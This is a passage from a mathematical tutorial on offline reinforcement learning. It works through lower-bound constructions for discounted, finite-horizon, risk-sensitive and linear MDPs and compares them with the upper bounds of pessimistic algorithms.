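| Informative, better action | 1 | same state with probability $p$, otherwise a new draw from $\mu$ |
| Informative, worse action | 1 | same state with probability $q$, otherwise a new draw from $\mu$ |
| State 0, first action | 4/7 | state 0 |
| State 0, second action | 0 | state 0 with probability $2\gamma-1$, otherwise a new draw from $\mu$ |

An informative state is like the stable condition of a patient who can receive one of two treatments. Both treatments give the same immediate reward, so the question is which one prevents a relapse for longer. After a relapse, the patient usually ends up in state 0, a chronic condition worth 4/7 per step.

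The process leaves an informative state with probability

$$1-p=(1-\gamma)(1-\kappa)\quad\text{or}\quad 1-q=(1-\gamma)(1+\kappa),\qquad\text{where }\ \kappa=224\,(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon/\gamma.$$

The staying probabilities $p$ and $q$ therefore lie equally far above and below $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.23, and the process leaves with probability 0.77% or 1.23% per step.

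The dataset consists of independent records, each with a state drawn from $\mu$ and an action chosen uniformly from the two available. Most records therefore come from state 0 and carry no information about $\theta$. State 0 has a second action so that an actual behaviour policy could produce these data. With this action, a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 leaves state 0 at the same rate as it leaves the informative states, so $\mu$ stays the same over time.

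The best policy should never use this second action, and the reward of 4/7 in state 0 ensures that it doesn't. Using the action once gives up 4/7, but moves the process to an informative state with probability $2(1-\gamma)/C$. Such a state is worth at most $\frac37\cdot\frac1{1-\gamma}$ more than state 0, so the expected gain is at most $6/(7C)$, which is below 4/7 whenever $C>3/2$. If the reward in state 0 were 1/4, using the action could be worthwhile for any $C$ below 6.

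### Checking the coverage

The policy starts in an informative state chosen uniformly at random. Under the best policy the process leaves with probability at most $1-\gamma$ per step, so it is in state 0 at time $t$ with probability at most $1-\gamma^t$. The occupancy of state 0 is therefore

$$d^*(0)\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t(1-\gamma^t)=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}<\frac12.$$

The informative states share the rest equally. Each better action has data probability $1/(2Cm)$, so its coverage ratio is

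$$\frac{(1-d^*(0))/m}{1/(2Cm)}=2C\,\big(1-d^*(0)\big),$$

which lies between $C$ and $2C$. The ratio for state 0 is at most $C/(C-1)$, which is smaller than $C$. Hence $C<C^*<2C$ for every sign vector. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C=4$ and 100 informative states, $C^*$ is about 5.1.

Coverage is poor here because the policy starts where the data are sparse. If the policy also started from $\mu$, $C^*$ would be at most 4 however large $C$ is, so the family would not include problems with poor coverage.

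### What a wrong choice costs

Assouad's lemma needs a loss that splits into local losses. In an MDP this is not automatic, because the value of a state depends on what the policy does in all the states that follow. Chen and colleagues get around the problem by assuming the best possible continuation after the process leaves state $s$, which can only raise the policy's value. Let $x=p\,\pi(\theta_s\mid s)+q\,(1-\pi(\theta_s\mid s))$ be the staying probability under policy $\pi$, and let $B$ be the expected value of a new draw from $\mu$ under the best policy. Then

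$$V^\pi(s)\ \le\ B+\frac{1-(1-\gamma)B}{1-\gamma x}.$$

The numerator is the advantage per step of staying over leaving, and $1/(1-\gamma x)$ is the discounted length of the stay. The right-hand side depends on $\pi$ only through its choice in state $s$. For the best policy the inequality is an equality with $x=p$. Subtracting gives

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \frac{\big(1-(1-\gamma)B\big)\,\gamma(p-x)}{(1-\gamma p)(1-\gamma x)}\ \ge\ 24\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\pi(\theta_s\mid s)\big).$$

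The number 24 follows from three facts: the advantage of staying is at least 3/14, the denominator is at most $4(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\gamma(p-x)$ equals $448(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$ times the probability of the worse action. In the example, always choosing the worse action in one state lowers that state's value from about 84.4 to 80.2, a loss of 4.1, which is larger than the guaranteed 2.4.

Averaging over the starting states, the suboptimality of any policy is at least

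$$\frac{24\varepsilon}{m}\sum_{s=1}^m\big(1-\pi(\theta_s\mid s)\big).$$

If two instances differ only in $\theta_s$, any policy's local losses in state $s$ on the two instances add up to exactly $24\varepsilon/m$, even if the policy randomises. Both conditions of the lemma hold with $\beta=24\varepsilon/m$.

### The third factor of the horizon

Neighbouring instances swap the staying probabilities of the two actions in one state. The sum of the KL divergences for one record of each action is at most

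$$(p-q)\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{(p-q)^2}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}=\frac{4\kappa^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma},$$

which is of order $(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2$. Two of the three factors arise because a total loss of $\varepsilon$ is only a share $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the largest possible value. To cause such a loss, $\kappa$ has to be of order $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and detecting a relative change $\kappa$ in the rate of an event takes about $1/\kappa^2$ occurrences of the event. The third factor arises because the event is rare: the process leaves in only about one record in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the records in which it stays carry almost no information.

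In the example, the sum is 0.0021. If we made the mistake described earlier for rare outcomes and used the variance of a fair coin instead, we would get 0.00008 and a false lower bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$.

Each action in each informative state has $n/(2Cm)$ records on average, so the KL divergence between neighbouring datasets is that number times the sum above. In the example, the divergence reaches 1/2 when the dataset has about 190,000 records. Each uncertain action then has about 240 records, with an expected 1.8 departures under the better action and 2.9 under the worse one.

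### The theorem, by two routes

Chen and colleagues state the result for $\gamma\ge2/3$, $S>12$, $C^*>2$ and $\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{672(1-\gamma)}$. There is a constant $c$ such that, if

$$n\ \le\ c\,\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

then every algorithm has a suboptimality above $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4 on some instance whose coverage coefficient lies between $C^*$ and $2C^*$. The limit on $\varepsilon$ keeps $\kappa$ at or below 1/2. It also means that the theorem covers only losses up to about 0.15% of the largest possible value.

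Their proof ends with Fano's method on a Gilbert–Varshamov packing, but Assouad's lemma is shorter. For all permitted values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between neighbours is at most 1/2 if

$$n\ \le\ \frac{Cm}{2\cdot10^6\,(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality then gives $\mathrm{TV}\le1/2$, and the lemma yields an expected suboptimality of at least

$$\frac m2\cdot\frac{24\varepsilon}{m}\cdot\frac12=6\varepsilon$$

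on some instance. The constant $2\cdot10^6$ has to work for every permitted combination, which makes it pessimistic. In the example it allows only 20,000 records, whereas the exact divergence allows 190,000.

To turn this expectation into a probability, we need an upper limit on the loss. The actual suboptimality can exceed $24\varepsilon$, as the example showed, but the sum of the local losses cannot. Applying the earlier conversion to that sum, with expectation $6\varepsilon$ and limit $24\varepsilon$, shows that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

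$$\frac{6\varepsilon-\varepsilon}{24\varepsilon-\varepsilon}=\frac5{23}\approx0.22.$$

The suboptimality is at least as large as the sum, so the same holds for it.

The probability 5/23 is slightly below the 1/4 from Fano's method. We can raise it to 1/4 by limiting the KL divergence between neighbours to 0.38. The Fano proof needs a divergence below about 0.09 when there are many states, so for the same probability Assouad's lemma shows that about four times as many records are still too few. At $S=13$, the smallest number of states the theorem covers, the factor is about eight. Part of the difference arises because Chen and colleagues bound the distance between members of the packing as if two members could differ in every coordinate. Assouad's lemma also works with a single informative state, where a large packing does not exist.

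### How much a longer horizon costs

Moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ lengthens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the lower bound on the number of records grows by a factor of 1,000. But a loss of 0.01 is a much stricter target when the total reward can reach 100 than when it can reach 10. If $\varepsilon$ is instead a fixed share $f$ of the largest possible value, so that $\varepsilon=f/(1-\gamma)$, the requirement is of order

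$$\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)f^2},$$

and it grows only by a factor of 10.

If a hospital records the same patients every half hour instead of every hour and the horizon stays at 100 hours, $1/(1-\gamma)$ doubles. In the second version, this doubles the number of records needed for a given share. Each patient also supplies twice as many records, so the number of patients needed stays about the same.

### How the upper bound came down from the fifth power to the third

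The gap that Rashidinejad and colleagues left in 2021 was between a lower bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ and an algorithm that needed $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$. The algorithm, called VI-LCB, estimates the transition probabilities from the data and then computes values step by step. Each iteration replaces the current estimate by

$$Q(s,a)=\max\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\widehat P_{s,a}V-b(s,a),\,0\big\},\qquad V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a),$$

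where $\widehat P_{s,a}V$ is the average estimated value of the next state and $b(s,a)$ is a penalty for having few records. The learned policy picks the action with the largest $Q$.

The gap closed a year later, when Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed two parts of the algorithm. A rough calculation shows how much each change saves. As in the bandit, pessimism limits the loss to the penalties along the best policy's path, and errors accumulate over the effective horizon. Up to constants and logarithms,

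$$\text{loss}\ \lesssim\ \frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_sd^*(s)\,b(s,\pi^*(s)).$$

The 2021 penalty relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that the value of the next state lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is then about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big/\sqrt{n\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of $C^*$, the loss is of order $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{SC^*/n}$, so the number of records needed grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$. Splitting the data raised the power from four to five, because the algorithm used fresh records in each of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ iterations and so had only a small part of the dataset for each one.

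The new penalty relies on Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the next state's value and not its whole range. In the hard instances the difference is large. With $\gamma=0.99$, the process nearly always stays where it is, so the next value has a standard deviation of about 2, although values can range from 0 to 100. In other MDPs single steps can be far more variable, but not all of them along the same path. The discounted one-step variances add up to something comparable to the variance of the total reward, at most of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their average under the best policy's occupancy is therefore at most of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss becomes

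$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac1{1-\gamma}}=\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^3n}}.$$

This calculation assumes that the algorithm can use all its records in every iteration. The estimated values then depend on the same records as the estimated transition probabilities, but the usual concentration inequalities require independence. Li and colleagues handle this by changing one state $s$ at a time. In the modified MDP, the process never leaves $s$ and receives a fixed reward there, so the values in this MDP do not depend on any transition recorded from $s$. For a suitable reward, these values agree with the original ones. The suitable reward depends on the data, but proving the inequality for a fine grid of possible rewards is enough.

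The algorithm attains the rate for every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, even when the dataset is much smaller than the number of unknown transition probabilities, so learning a good policy does not require an accurate model of every transition.

As in the bandit, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the example with 100 informative states, the guarantee with the published constants needs more than $10^{17}$ records, while the lower bound shows only that 190,000 are not enough. Li and colleagues describe their constants as conservative.

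For data from near-experts there was a second gap. The lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3n}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2n},$$

so it falls as $1/n$ when $C^*=1$, as in the contextual bandit. They showed that VI-LCB also attains a $1/n$ rate when $C^*$ is within about $1/n$ of 1, with a worse dependence on the horizon. They conjectured that the algorithm adapts to every $C^*$ in between and confirmed this in a simple finite-horizon example. The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes $C^*>2$ and does not cover this range.

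### Finite horizons

With $H$ steps per episode and transition probabilities that may change from step to step, the best possible number of trajectories is of order

$$K\approx\frac{H^3SC^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, where $C^*$ is the largest coverage ratio at any step. Each trajectory has $H$ transitions, so this is $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. The fourth power fits the discounted result. If the rules can change at every step, each combination of a state and a step poses its own question, so $HS$ replaces $S$, while $H$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doubling the horizon requires eight times as many trajectories at a fixed $\varepsilon$, or twice as many if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of $H$.

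The table shows Li and colleagues' comparison of several pessimistic methods by the power of the horizon in the number of transitions. Q-learning updates its value estimates one record at a time without estimating transition probabilities, which saves memory.

| Method | Discounted | Finite horizon | Accuracy for which the rate is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Hoeffding penalty | 5 | 6 | none |
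| Q-learning, Hoeffding penalty | 5 | 6 | none |
| Q-learning with variance reduction | 3 | 4 | $\varepsilon\le1-\gamma$, or $\varepsilon\le1/H$ |
| Value iteration, Bernstein penalty, all or half of the data | 3 | 4 | all |

According to Chen and colleagues, with a Bernstein penalty alone, the number of records discounted Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for small $\varepsilon$. Variance reduction removes the last excess factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. At $\gamma=0.99$, the variance-reduced method is optimal for $\varepsilon\le0.01$, a ten-thousandth of the largest possible value. Reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ with $S=100$ and $C^*=4$ takes on the order of $4\cdot10^{12}$ records. An earlier variance-reduced form of value iteration for finite horizons needed on the order of $H^9SC^*$ transitions before its rate became optimal,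 which is $4\cdot10^{20}$ for $H=100$ and the same $S$ and $C^*$.

Trajectories complicate the finite-horizon algorithm because how often a state appears at one step depends on the transitions before it. Li and colleagues split the trajectories into two halves. For each state and step, the count in the second half, minus a safety margin, determines how many transitions to keep from the first. The kept transitions then behave almost like independent draws, and the algorithm loses about half its data, whereas earlier methods divided the data into $H$ parts. The margin is so wide that, with $H=S=100$ and a failure parameter of 0.05, the published formula keeps no transitions for a state and step with fewer than about 1,220 records in the second half.

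### Clipped coverage

The coefficient $C^*$ can exaggerate the difficulty when the best policy spends most of its time in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states, and the best policy spends 90% of its time in one of them. The data cover all states and both actions equally, so each pair has probability 0.005. Then $C^*=0.9/0.005=180$, although every state has the same number of records. Li and colleagues replace it with the clipped coefficient

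$$C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^*(s,a),1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)},$$

which is $0.01/0.005=2$ in this example. Their upper bound holds with $C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$ in place of $C^*$, so the number of records it requires falls by a factor of 90.

Coverage enters the calculation through the sum of $d^*(s)/\mu(s,\pi^*(s))$ over the $S$ states. Each state with $d^*(s)\le1/S$ contributes at most $C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$, so together these states contribute at most $SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$. For each of the other states, $\mu(s,\pi^*(s))$ is at least $1/(SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}})$, so the state contributes at most $SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}\,d^*(s)$. Their occupancies add up to at most 1, so these states also contribute at most $SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$ in total, and the whole sum is at most $2SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$.

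The clipped coefficient is at most $C^*$ and can be as small as $1/S$. At $1/S$, the required sample size is of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which does not depend on the number of states. This can happen only when the best policy spends nearly all its time in a few well-recorded states, and Li and colleagues caution that real data often do not look like this.

Clipping also removes the need for a hypercube in the lower-bound proof. Li and colleagues obtain $SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ from only two MDPs. Two are enough because a single state can determine most of the value and still appear with probability only $1/(SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}})$ in the data, which leaves about $n/(SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}})$ records for telling the two MDPs apart. The unclipped $C^*$ is about $SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$ in this problem, so the same two MDPs give a bound in terms of $C^*$ without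 the factor $S$. To obtain a bound proportional to $SC^*$, a proof must spread the loss over many states, as the hypercube does.

### Objectives that take risk into account

Expected total reward treats a safe treatment and a gamble with the same average alike. The entropic risk measure replaces the expectation of a random reward $X$ by

$$\rho(X)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big],$$

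where $\beta>0$ means aversion to risk and $\beta<0$ a preference for it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\rho(X)$ approaches the ordinary expectation. With $\beta=0.1$, a fair coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth only about 6.9. Bahrami and colleagues apply the measure at every step, so the value of a state is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the risk-adjusted value of the next state. Using Assouad's lemma, they show that learning a policy with loss at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

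$$\frac{SC^*_{\mathrm{clip}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac2\beta\,\sinh\frac{\beta}{2(1-\gamma)}\right)^2$$

records, where $\sinh x=(e^x-e^{-x})/2$. For small $\beta$ the squared term is about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives back the cubic rate. For larger $\beta$ the requirement grows exponentially in the horizon. The table compares it with the limit at $\beta=0$ for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ below about 0.019.

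| $\lvert\beta\rvert$ | Records compared with $\beta=0$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.05 | 5.9 times |
| 0.1 | 220 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 million times |

With $|\beta|=0.1$, moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies the requirement by roughly 200,000, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary objective.

The hard MDPs differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Only the first decision matters, and it leads either to a good state that gives reward 1 at every step or to a bad state that gives none. The better action leads to the good state with probability $p+\alpha$ and the worse one with probability $p$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $p$ is close to 1/2, so neither outcome is rare. The third factor of the horizon now comes from the data. The best policy visits the decision states only at time zero, so each has occupancy $1-\gamma$ divided by the number of decision states. The coverage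 condition allows these decisions to be just as rare in the dataset. If a learner could sample any state at will, this factor would disappear, and Bahrami and colleagues note that the same construction then gives only $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$.

For a risk-averse learner, the construction sets $p=1/(1+e^{-\beta/(1-\gamma)})$, which makes reaching the bad state rare. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.1$, its probability under the worse action is about 1 in 22,000. This risk lowers the expected total reward by less than 0.01 but lowers the risk-adjusted value from 99 to about 92. The learner must therefore distinguish between tiny probabilities of an event that rarely appears in the data. For a risk-seeking learner, $p$ is tiny and the rare event is reaching the good state.

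Bahrami and colleagues also give a pessimistic algorithm with the same exponential factor, but its guarantee exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)d^*_{\min})$, where $d^*_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy of any state under the best policy. Since $d^*_{\min}$ is at most $1/S$, the factor is at least 10,000 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$. If the best policy never visits some state, the guarantee becomes infinite. The hard instances used to prove the lower bound contain such states, so the upper bound does not apply to them.

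The exponential growth is not a feature of every risk measure. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* studies finite-horizon problems for a class of measures of the form

$$\sup_b\big\{b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]\big\},$$

where $u$ is a concave utility function. The class includes the risk-averse entropic measure, a mean–variance criterion and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a given share of worst outcomes. The theorems assume that the slope of $u$ is at most some constant $L_u$ for arguments between $-H$ and $H$. For $H=100$, this constant is about 22,000 for the entropic measure with a risk parameter of 0.1. For CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes it is 20, whatever the horizon.

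The paper treats measures applied at every step and measures applied once to the total reward. In the second case, the best action can depend on the reward collected so far, so the algorithm adds the remaining distance to a target to the state. The paper also gives lower bounds for the general class. Bahrami and colleagues consider its bound hard to interpret because it contains the solution of an optimisation problem that depends on the choice of a further parameter.

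## Building hard instances from linear features

The lower bounds for MDPs so far grow with the number of states. As in the contextual bandit, learning with very many states requires an assumption that connects them. A common one is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. A proof then assigns the signs of the hypercube to the unknown weights of the features, because it can no longer choose a separate sign for each state.

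### Linear MDPs

A feature map $\phi$ gives each state and action a known vector of $d$ numbers, with length at most 1. In a linear MDP, also called a low-rank MDP,

$$r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi_h(s')\rangle,$$

where the weights $w_h$ and the vectors $\psi_h(s')$ are unknown.

The transition formula is easiest to understand when the features are nonnegative and sum to one. Suppose a patient on some drug has features $(0.7,0.3)$. The next state then comes from one distribution with probability 0.7 and from another with probability 0.3, say those of recovering and deteriorating patients. Both distributions are unknown and shared by all patients, and the features determine only the mixture weights.

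For any function $V$ of the next state,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\ \sum_{s'}\psi_h(s')V(s')\Big\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the features for any $V$, so an algorithm can estimate values by regression on $d$ features. It can still do so after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated values, and *A Tutorial* (2025) gives this as a reason pessimism works in linear MDPs. An MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions is the special case $d=SA$, where each feature vector has a single 1.

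*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) compares linear MDPs with two weaker assumptions. One requires that a Bellman backup of any linear function is also linear. The other requires only that the value function of every policy is linear, and some problems that satisfy it need exponentially many records. A lower bound for linear MDPs also holds under both weaker assumptions, because every linear MDP satisfies them.

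### Ten drugs, changed one at a time

Zanette and colleagues need only one state for their lower bound. An action can be thought of as an adjustment of $d$ drugs, with $+1$ for raising a dose, $-1$ for lowering it and 0 for leaving it alone, so the set of actions is $\{-1,0,1\}^d$. The features are

$$\phi(a)=\Big(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2d}},\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

The last entry makes the transitions linear. With $\psi=(0,\dots,0,\sqrt2)$, the process stays in the single state with probability 1 under every action.

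At each step $h$, a hidden vector $u_h\in\{-1,1\}^d$ determines the right direction for each drug. Rewards have standard normal noise and mean

$$r_h(a)=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\langle a,u_h\rangle,$$

so the weights are $(\delta u_h,0)$. One formula in the paper prints $2\sqrt d$ in the denominator, but the product of features and weights gives $\sqrt{2d}$, which the rest of the proof uses. With one sign per drug and step, the hypercube has $dH$ coordinates.

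The dataset has $n_H=n/H$ records for each step. One action in the data changes nothing, and $d$ others each raise the dose of a single drug. Each of these $d+1$ actions appears $n_H/(d+1)$ times per step.

With ten drugs, five days and a million records, there are 50 signs in total and 200,000 records for each day. The learner can choose among 59,049 combinations each day, and doctors tried 11 of them.

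### The calculation

Let $\bar a_{hi}$ be the average setting of drug $i$ at step $h$ under policy $\pi$. The best policy always chooses $u_h$, so the suboptimality of $\pi$ is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2d}}\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{i=1}^d\big(1-u_{hi}\,\bar a_{hi}\big).$$

If $\bar a_{hi}$ has the wrong sign, its term in the sum is at least 1. Each wrong sign therefore costs at least $\delta/\sqrt{2d}$.

Two neighbours differ in the effect of one drug at one step. Only the records that raise this drug at this step bear on the difference, and their mean reward differs by $2\delta/\sqrt{2d}$ between the two instances. Each of them adds $\delta^2/d$ to the KL divergence. Zanette and colleagues count $n_H/d$ such records, slightly more than the actual $n_H/(d+1)$, which is safe because it only weakens the bound. This gives

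$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{n_H}{d}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{d}=\frac{n_H\,\delta^2}{d^2}.$$

With $\delta=d/\sqrt{2n_H}$ the divergence is at most $1/2$, so Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV}\le1/2$. By Assouad's lemma, at least a quarter of the $dH$ signs are wrong on average at the worst corner, and the expected loss is at least

$$\frac{dH}{4}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2d}}=\frac18\,dH\sqrt{\frac d{n_H}}.$$

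In the example, $\delta\approx0.016$ and each wrong sign adds at least 0.0035 to the loss. An average of 12.5 wrong signs gives a loss of about 0.044, a quarter of the best policy's gain over leaving every dose unchanged.

The result requires $n\ge2d^3H^3$, which is 250,000 records here. With fewer records, $\delta$ would exceed $1/(2\sqrt d\,H)$, the limit Zanette and colleagues set to keep all values within the range for which they analyse their algorithm.

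Rounding the policy to signs again halves the bound. The local losses on two neighbours add up to $2\delta/\sqrt{2d}$ for every policy, so applying the lemma without rounding raises the bound to 0.088. For comparison, a rule that follows the sign of each drug's average recorded reward gets about 16 of the 50 signs wrong. It loses $2\delta/\sqrt{2d}$ on each, or 0.112 in total.

To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, an algorithm needs at least $d^3H^3/(64\varepsilon^2)$ records, provided this number meets the condition on $n$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 20 million records, and doubling the number of drugs would multiply it by eight.

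The gap between the best and second-best actions again shrinks as the dataset grows. For a fixed gap $\Delta_{\min}$, *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) proves upper and lower bounds that both fall as $1/(\Delta_{\min}K)$ in the number of trajectories $K$, up to logarithms. The bounds depend differently on the horizon, dimension and coverage. The upper bound also requires the best policy's actions to occur in the data, which they do not when doctors change one drug at a time.

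### A best policy that never appears in the data

The best policy changes all ten drugs every day, but no record shows that, so the coverage coefficient $C^*$ is infinite. Linearity still makes learning possible, because the learner can add up the effects of the separate drugs.

The errors also add up. If doctors had changed all the drugs at random in every record, each record would provide evidence about all $d$ signs at its step. The KL divergence between neighbours would be $n_H\delta^2/d$, $d$ times as large as when doctors change one drug at a time, and the lower bound would fall to $dH/(8\sqrt{n_H})$, or 0.014 in the example. Changing one drug at a time makes the bound $\sqrt d$ times as large, so bringing it down to the same value takes $d$ times as many records.

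Learners that choose their own actions can make such combined changes. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a hypercube argument by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, which shows that the total loss over $T$ rounds of a linear bandit with actions in $[-1,1]^d$ is at least of order $d\sqrt T$, or $d/\sqrt T$ per round. The per-round rate is the same as for a one-step dataset in which doctors change every drug at random.

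*Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) studies learners that have $T_{\mathrm{off}}$ logged records and can make $T$ further trials. With actions in the unit ball, a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt{T+T_{\mathrm{off}}}$ holds for every logged dataset, so no choice of logged actions removes the factor $d$. If the dataset has almost no information about $k$ directions in feature space, a lower bound of order $k/\sqrt{T+k}$ also holds, however well the dataset covers the other directions.

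One missing direction can matter more to the lower bound than the total number of features. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a dataset that covers every action well except one, which never appears. The lower bound then depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue of the offline data's expected feature matrix, which measures how well the data covers the weakest direction.

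### Coverage as a covariance matrix

With linear features, the number of records of an action no longer measures how much the data reveal about it. The matrix

$$\Sigma_h=I+\sum_{\text{records at step }h}\phi\,\phi^\top$$

takes over this role. The norm $\|\phi\|_{\Sigma_h^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\phi}$ is roughly the standard error of a regression's prediction for an action with features $\phi$, if the noise has variance 1. Its inverse square is the number of direct trials of the action that would give the same precision.

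For the data with one drug changed at a time, and ignoring the small effect of $I$,

$$\|\phi(a)\|^2_{\Sigma_h^{-1}}=\frac{d+1}{n_H}\Big[\sum_ia_i^2+\Big(1-\sum_ia_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The first sum comes from errors in the single-drug averages. The other term appears because each drug's effect is measured relative to the reward with no change. To predict the reward for raising all ten drugs, a regression adds the ten single-drug averages and subtracts the no-change average nine times, which multiplies any error in that average by nine.

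The middle column of the table shows the equivalent number of direct trials for the original data. For the last column, half of the 200,000 daily records change nothing and the rest are split equally among the ten drugs.

| Action | Equal split | Half without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one drug | 18,182 | 10,000 |
| Raise five, lower five | 1,653 | 990 |
| Raise all ten | 200 | 552 |
| Lower all ten | 139 | 452 |

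The calculation reveals a mistake in the last step of the published proof. Zanette and colleagues restate their lower bound in terms of

$$U(\pi)=\sqrt d\,\sum_{h=1}^H\big\|\bar\phi_h^\pi\big\|_{\Sigma_h^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\phi_h^\pi$ is the average feature vector of policy $\pi$ at step $h$. For this they need the norm to be at most of order $d/\sqrt{n_H}$ for every policy. But with an equal split, the norm for raising all the drugs is of order $d\sqrt{d/n_H}$. A factor of $d$ is missing from their bound on one block of the inverse matrix.

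The larger share of records without changes fixes the proof. The norm is then at most $2(d+1)/\sqrt{n_H}$ for every policy. Each drug has about half as many records as before, so $\delta$ can be $\sqrt2$ times as large and the lower bound rises to 0.0625 in the example. For $n\ge4d^3H^3$, the loss of any algorithm on the worst instance is at least $U(\pi)/23$ for every policy $\pi$. The original bound of 0.044 is unaffected because it does not use the matrix.

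Zanette and colleagues also give a pessimistic algorithm whose loss is at most of order $U(\pi^*)$, up to logarithmic factors and an optimisation error that shrinks with more computing time. It gets a low estimate of each policy's value by shifting the regression weights, which keeps the estimated values linear. The earlier method, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty that contains a $d\times d$ matrix, so its estimated values come from a set with about $d^2$ free parameters instead of $d$. Guarding against errors for every value function in that set makes the penalty $\sqrt d$ times larger.

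The bounds match for these particular datasets, but other linear problems may be easier than $U(\pi^*)$ suggests. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, upper bounds of this form exceed the optimal rate by a factor of $\sqrt A$. With 100 actions, they overstate the loss by a factor of 10 and the number of records needed by a factor of 100.

Coverage conditions on feature covariances can also replace conditions on how often each action occurs. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for problems where every policy's value function is linear in the features. In one version of the result, the coverage condition involves only the feature covariances of all policies. This version does not require the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance to be positive, or linear functions to remain linear after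 a Bellman backup.

### Weighting records by their variance

Ordinary regression gives every record the same weight, although the value of the next state may be nearly certain for some patients and very uncertain for others.

Suppose 100 records of a feature come from patients whose next value has standard deviation 1, and another 100 come from patients whose next value has standard deviation 10. The plain average of the next values has variance of about 0.25. Weighting each record by the inverse of its variance reduces this to about 0.01.

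Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, use such weights in pessimistic value iteration. They replace $\Sigma_h$ by

$$\Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{records at step }h}\frac{\phi\,\phi^\top}{\sigma_h^2(s,a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, or 1 if the variance is smaller. The main part of the guarantee then has no explicit factor of $H$. Leaving aside the minimum of 1, steps with deterministic transitions contribute nothing to this part, and if all transitions are deterministic, the loss falls as $1/K$ and not as $1/\sqrt K$.

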